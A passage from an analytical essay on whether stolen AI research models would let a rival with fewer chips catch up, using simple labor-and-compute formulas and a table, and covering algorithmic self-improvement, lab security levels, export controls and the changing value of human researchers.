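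A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Google's research may have sped up in between, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. Anthropic may also be getting more out of its agents than Google is. The evidence supports a moderate speedup at one or more leading labs but doesn't yet show the tenfold acceleration that people worry about most.

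### What a stolen research model would know

The third premise is the least tested. Weights hold what a model learned in training, which may not include its developer's latest experiments. When OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code, for example, it used code that was not in their training data. A thief who took only the weights might get a model that is excellent at research but was never trained on the company's notes.

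That researcher could still rediscover some of the methods, and a thief inside the company's network might also copy the notes. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might be able to steal the weights. They consider the recipe easier to steal, as RAND's work on insights would suggest.

### A thief with a tenth of the chips

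Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's research model does all of the leader's research. A rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, and its human researchers supply only 1 percent as much labor as the leader's copies of the model. If the rival steals the model and divides its chips between copies and experiments in the same way as the leader, it can run a tenth as many of each.

Let L be the thief's research labor and K its compute for experiments, both as shares of the leader's. Its research speed depends on how far labor can replace experiments. If labor can't replace them at all, the scarcer input sets the pace:

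speed = the smaller of L and K

Greenblatt's formula, with its assumed exponents, allows partial replacement:

speed = L^0.55 × K^0.45

And if each can fully replace the other, with the same weights:

speed = 0.55 × L + 0.45 × K

| The thief's position | L | K | Speed with no replacement | Speed with partial replacement | Speed with full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 1% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
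| After the theft, with a tenth as many copies | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After the theft, with as many copies as the leader | 100% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 60% |

With a tenth of the leader's supply of both inputs, the thief works at a tenth of the leader's speed under every assumption. How much the theft sped it up depends on whether labor can replace experiments. The theft made the thief ten times as fast if labor can't replace them, because the thief was short of labor, but only twice as fast if labor can fully replace them.

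In the last row, the thief diverts chips from serving customers until it runs as many research copies as the leader, without cutting its experiments. This is possible if the leader uses only a small share of its chips for research copies. The extra copies are useless if every idea needs an experiment, but very useful if careful thought can replace most experiments.

The second row also shows that copied talent differs from hired talent, because copies of a model need a data center to think and people don't. In the earlier calculation, a rival that hired the leader's whole human team progressed at 35 percent of the leader's speed with a tenth of the leader's research compute.

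All three formulas assume that doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research, but the gain may be smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast suggests that a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about 31 percent of the leader's speed. If the leader had only 3.5 times the thief's compute, the thief would work at 53 percent of the leader's speed by Parrack's estimate, or 29 percent if speed were proportional to compute.

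If automation made the leader's research ten times as fast as it was when people did it, the thief in the second row would work at the leader's old pace. Six months after the theft, the leader would have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the thief half a year's worth. The leader's chip advantage would have rebuilt its lead, but a second theft would erase that four-and-a-half-year lead at once. Fast research therefore makes lasting access to a leader's network far more valuable than it is today.

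### Whether a stolen model could improve itself on few chips

The example holds each side's speed constant, but a research model might use its discoveries to build a better researcher. The thief can't quickly get more chips, so it would depend on better methods to keep speeding up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines whether AI progress could feed on itself in this way while compute stays fixed. In many models, the answer depends on

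r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose research inputs double while methods become 2.3 times as efficient. Then r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of inputs, is about 1.2, and each round of research makes a larger one possible. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but diminishing returns slow it when r is below 1. A thief with a small cluster would benefit greatly from a high r, since the cluster could eventually produce very capable models. If r were low, the thief would need more chips to keep up the pace.

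Methods that help only at large scale make efficiency gains harder to measure. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, which would be a 2.5-fold gain at fixed compute.

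Davidson thinks the correction is probably small for companies that measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data. It could be larger for a thief, who would be working at a smaller scale than the leader was when it chose its methods.

### Security before the model exists

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a LessWrong post from December, Harjas (2026) argues that the United States shouldn't let its labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. American labs justify racing ahead by pointing to China. But according to Harjas, cybersecurity startups have broken into frontier labs within hours, so a state could easily steal their secrets. If a state stole a superhuman automated researcher, the United States would lose its lead just when it wanted to use that lead to make AI safe.

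The theft would erase the leader's advantage in models but not in chips. In the table's second row, the leader could slow its research to a tenth of full speed before the thief matched its pace. A lead in chips would therefore still leave time for safety work, though much less if the gap were only 3.5-fold.

Participants in earlier forum debates would want a company's weights to be safe from a top-priority operation by a leading state (RAND's level 5) by the time AI makes research ten times as fast. Soon after that point, they would want the same level of protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorized use of the model inside the company. They were less sure that level 5 would be essential if AI multiplied only research labor by ten, which would make progress about 3.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

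Others in those debates doubted that any company could protect a file it uses every day from such an attacker for two years. They thought the isolation required would practically shut the company down. AI Frontiers argues that level 5 is too expensive for any single company and calls for the government to share intelligence and help with the defenses.

Time is the harder problem, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, while RAND's strictest security levels take years to prepare. If that forecast is right, security can't be ready in time at the present pace, which is why the forecasters and Harjas both want companies to slow down. If Naam is right, companies have longer but would still need to start early.

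### Why chips might matter more

People who put compute first can accept that a model able to do AI research would be the most valuable file in the world and still guard chips, because every copy of the model needs chips to run. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of compute a day. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, that would rent about 480 chips around the clock. A data center with Horinger's estimated capacity could support the agents of about 170 such researchers, with nothing left for experiments. These are the heaviest users, and the bill may include more than the cost of chips, so the number of researchers it could support may be considerably higher.

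Automation also strengthens the case for export controls because a country can use extra chips to run more AI researchers. When people do the research, extra chips help only as far as the staff can use them.

AI Frontiers warns that if China stole such a model, its energy supply and willingness to build could be decisive. But China is constrained more by chips than by energy. Huawei lacks advanced memory and processors, and a stolen model would have to help fix those manufacturing problems before China could run it on a larger scale.

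Chip controls would not stop a spy who used the model on the leading company's own servers. A spy who could secretly give instructions to a few thousand copies would need no data center of their own. The company could cut off access once it discovered the spy, but it would first have to notice unusual requests among the huge number its own staff and agents make.

### Whether people become more or less valuable

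Automation could make human researchers either more valuable or nearly irrelevant, depending on what models remain bad at. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. METR's tests suggest models can't yet take over much of that work.

While agents still rely on people for judgment, they make good judgment more valuable, because one person's choice of direction can guide the work of hundreds of copies. This reliance also limits how much agents can speed up a project. If human judgment takes up a fifth of the time, even infinitely fast agents can't make the project more than five times as fast. A thief would need excellent researchers of its own to get much out of a stolen model. China has them, so the need for judgment would protect an American lead much less against China than against a country without a frontier lab.

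People whose main skill is carrying out other people's ideas would lose value first. A rival could use copies of an AI model to do much of their work, so it would have less reason to hire them away, except for the secrets they know.

Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as one so capable that a company would rather keep its models and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Once such a system exists, a rival would gain little from recruiting the leading company's staff for their research ability. Employees would still be a security risk, because they could help someone steal the weights.
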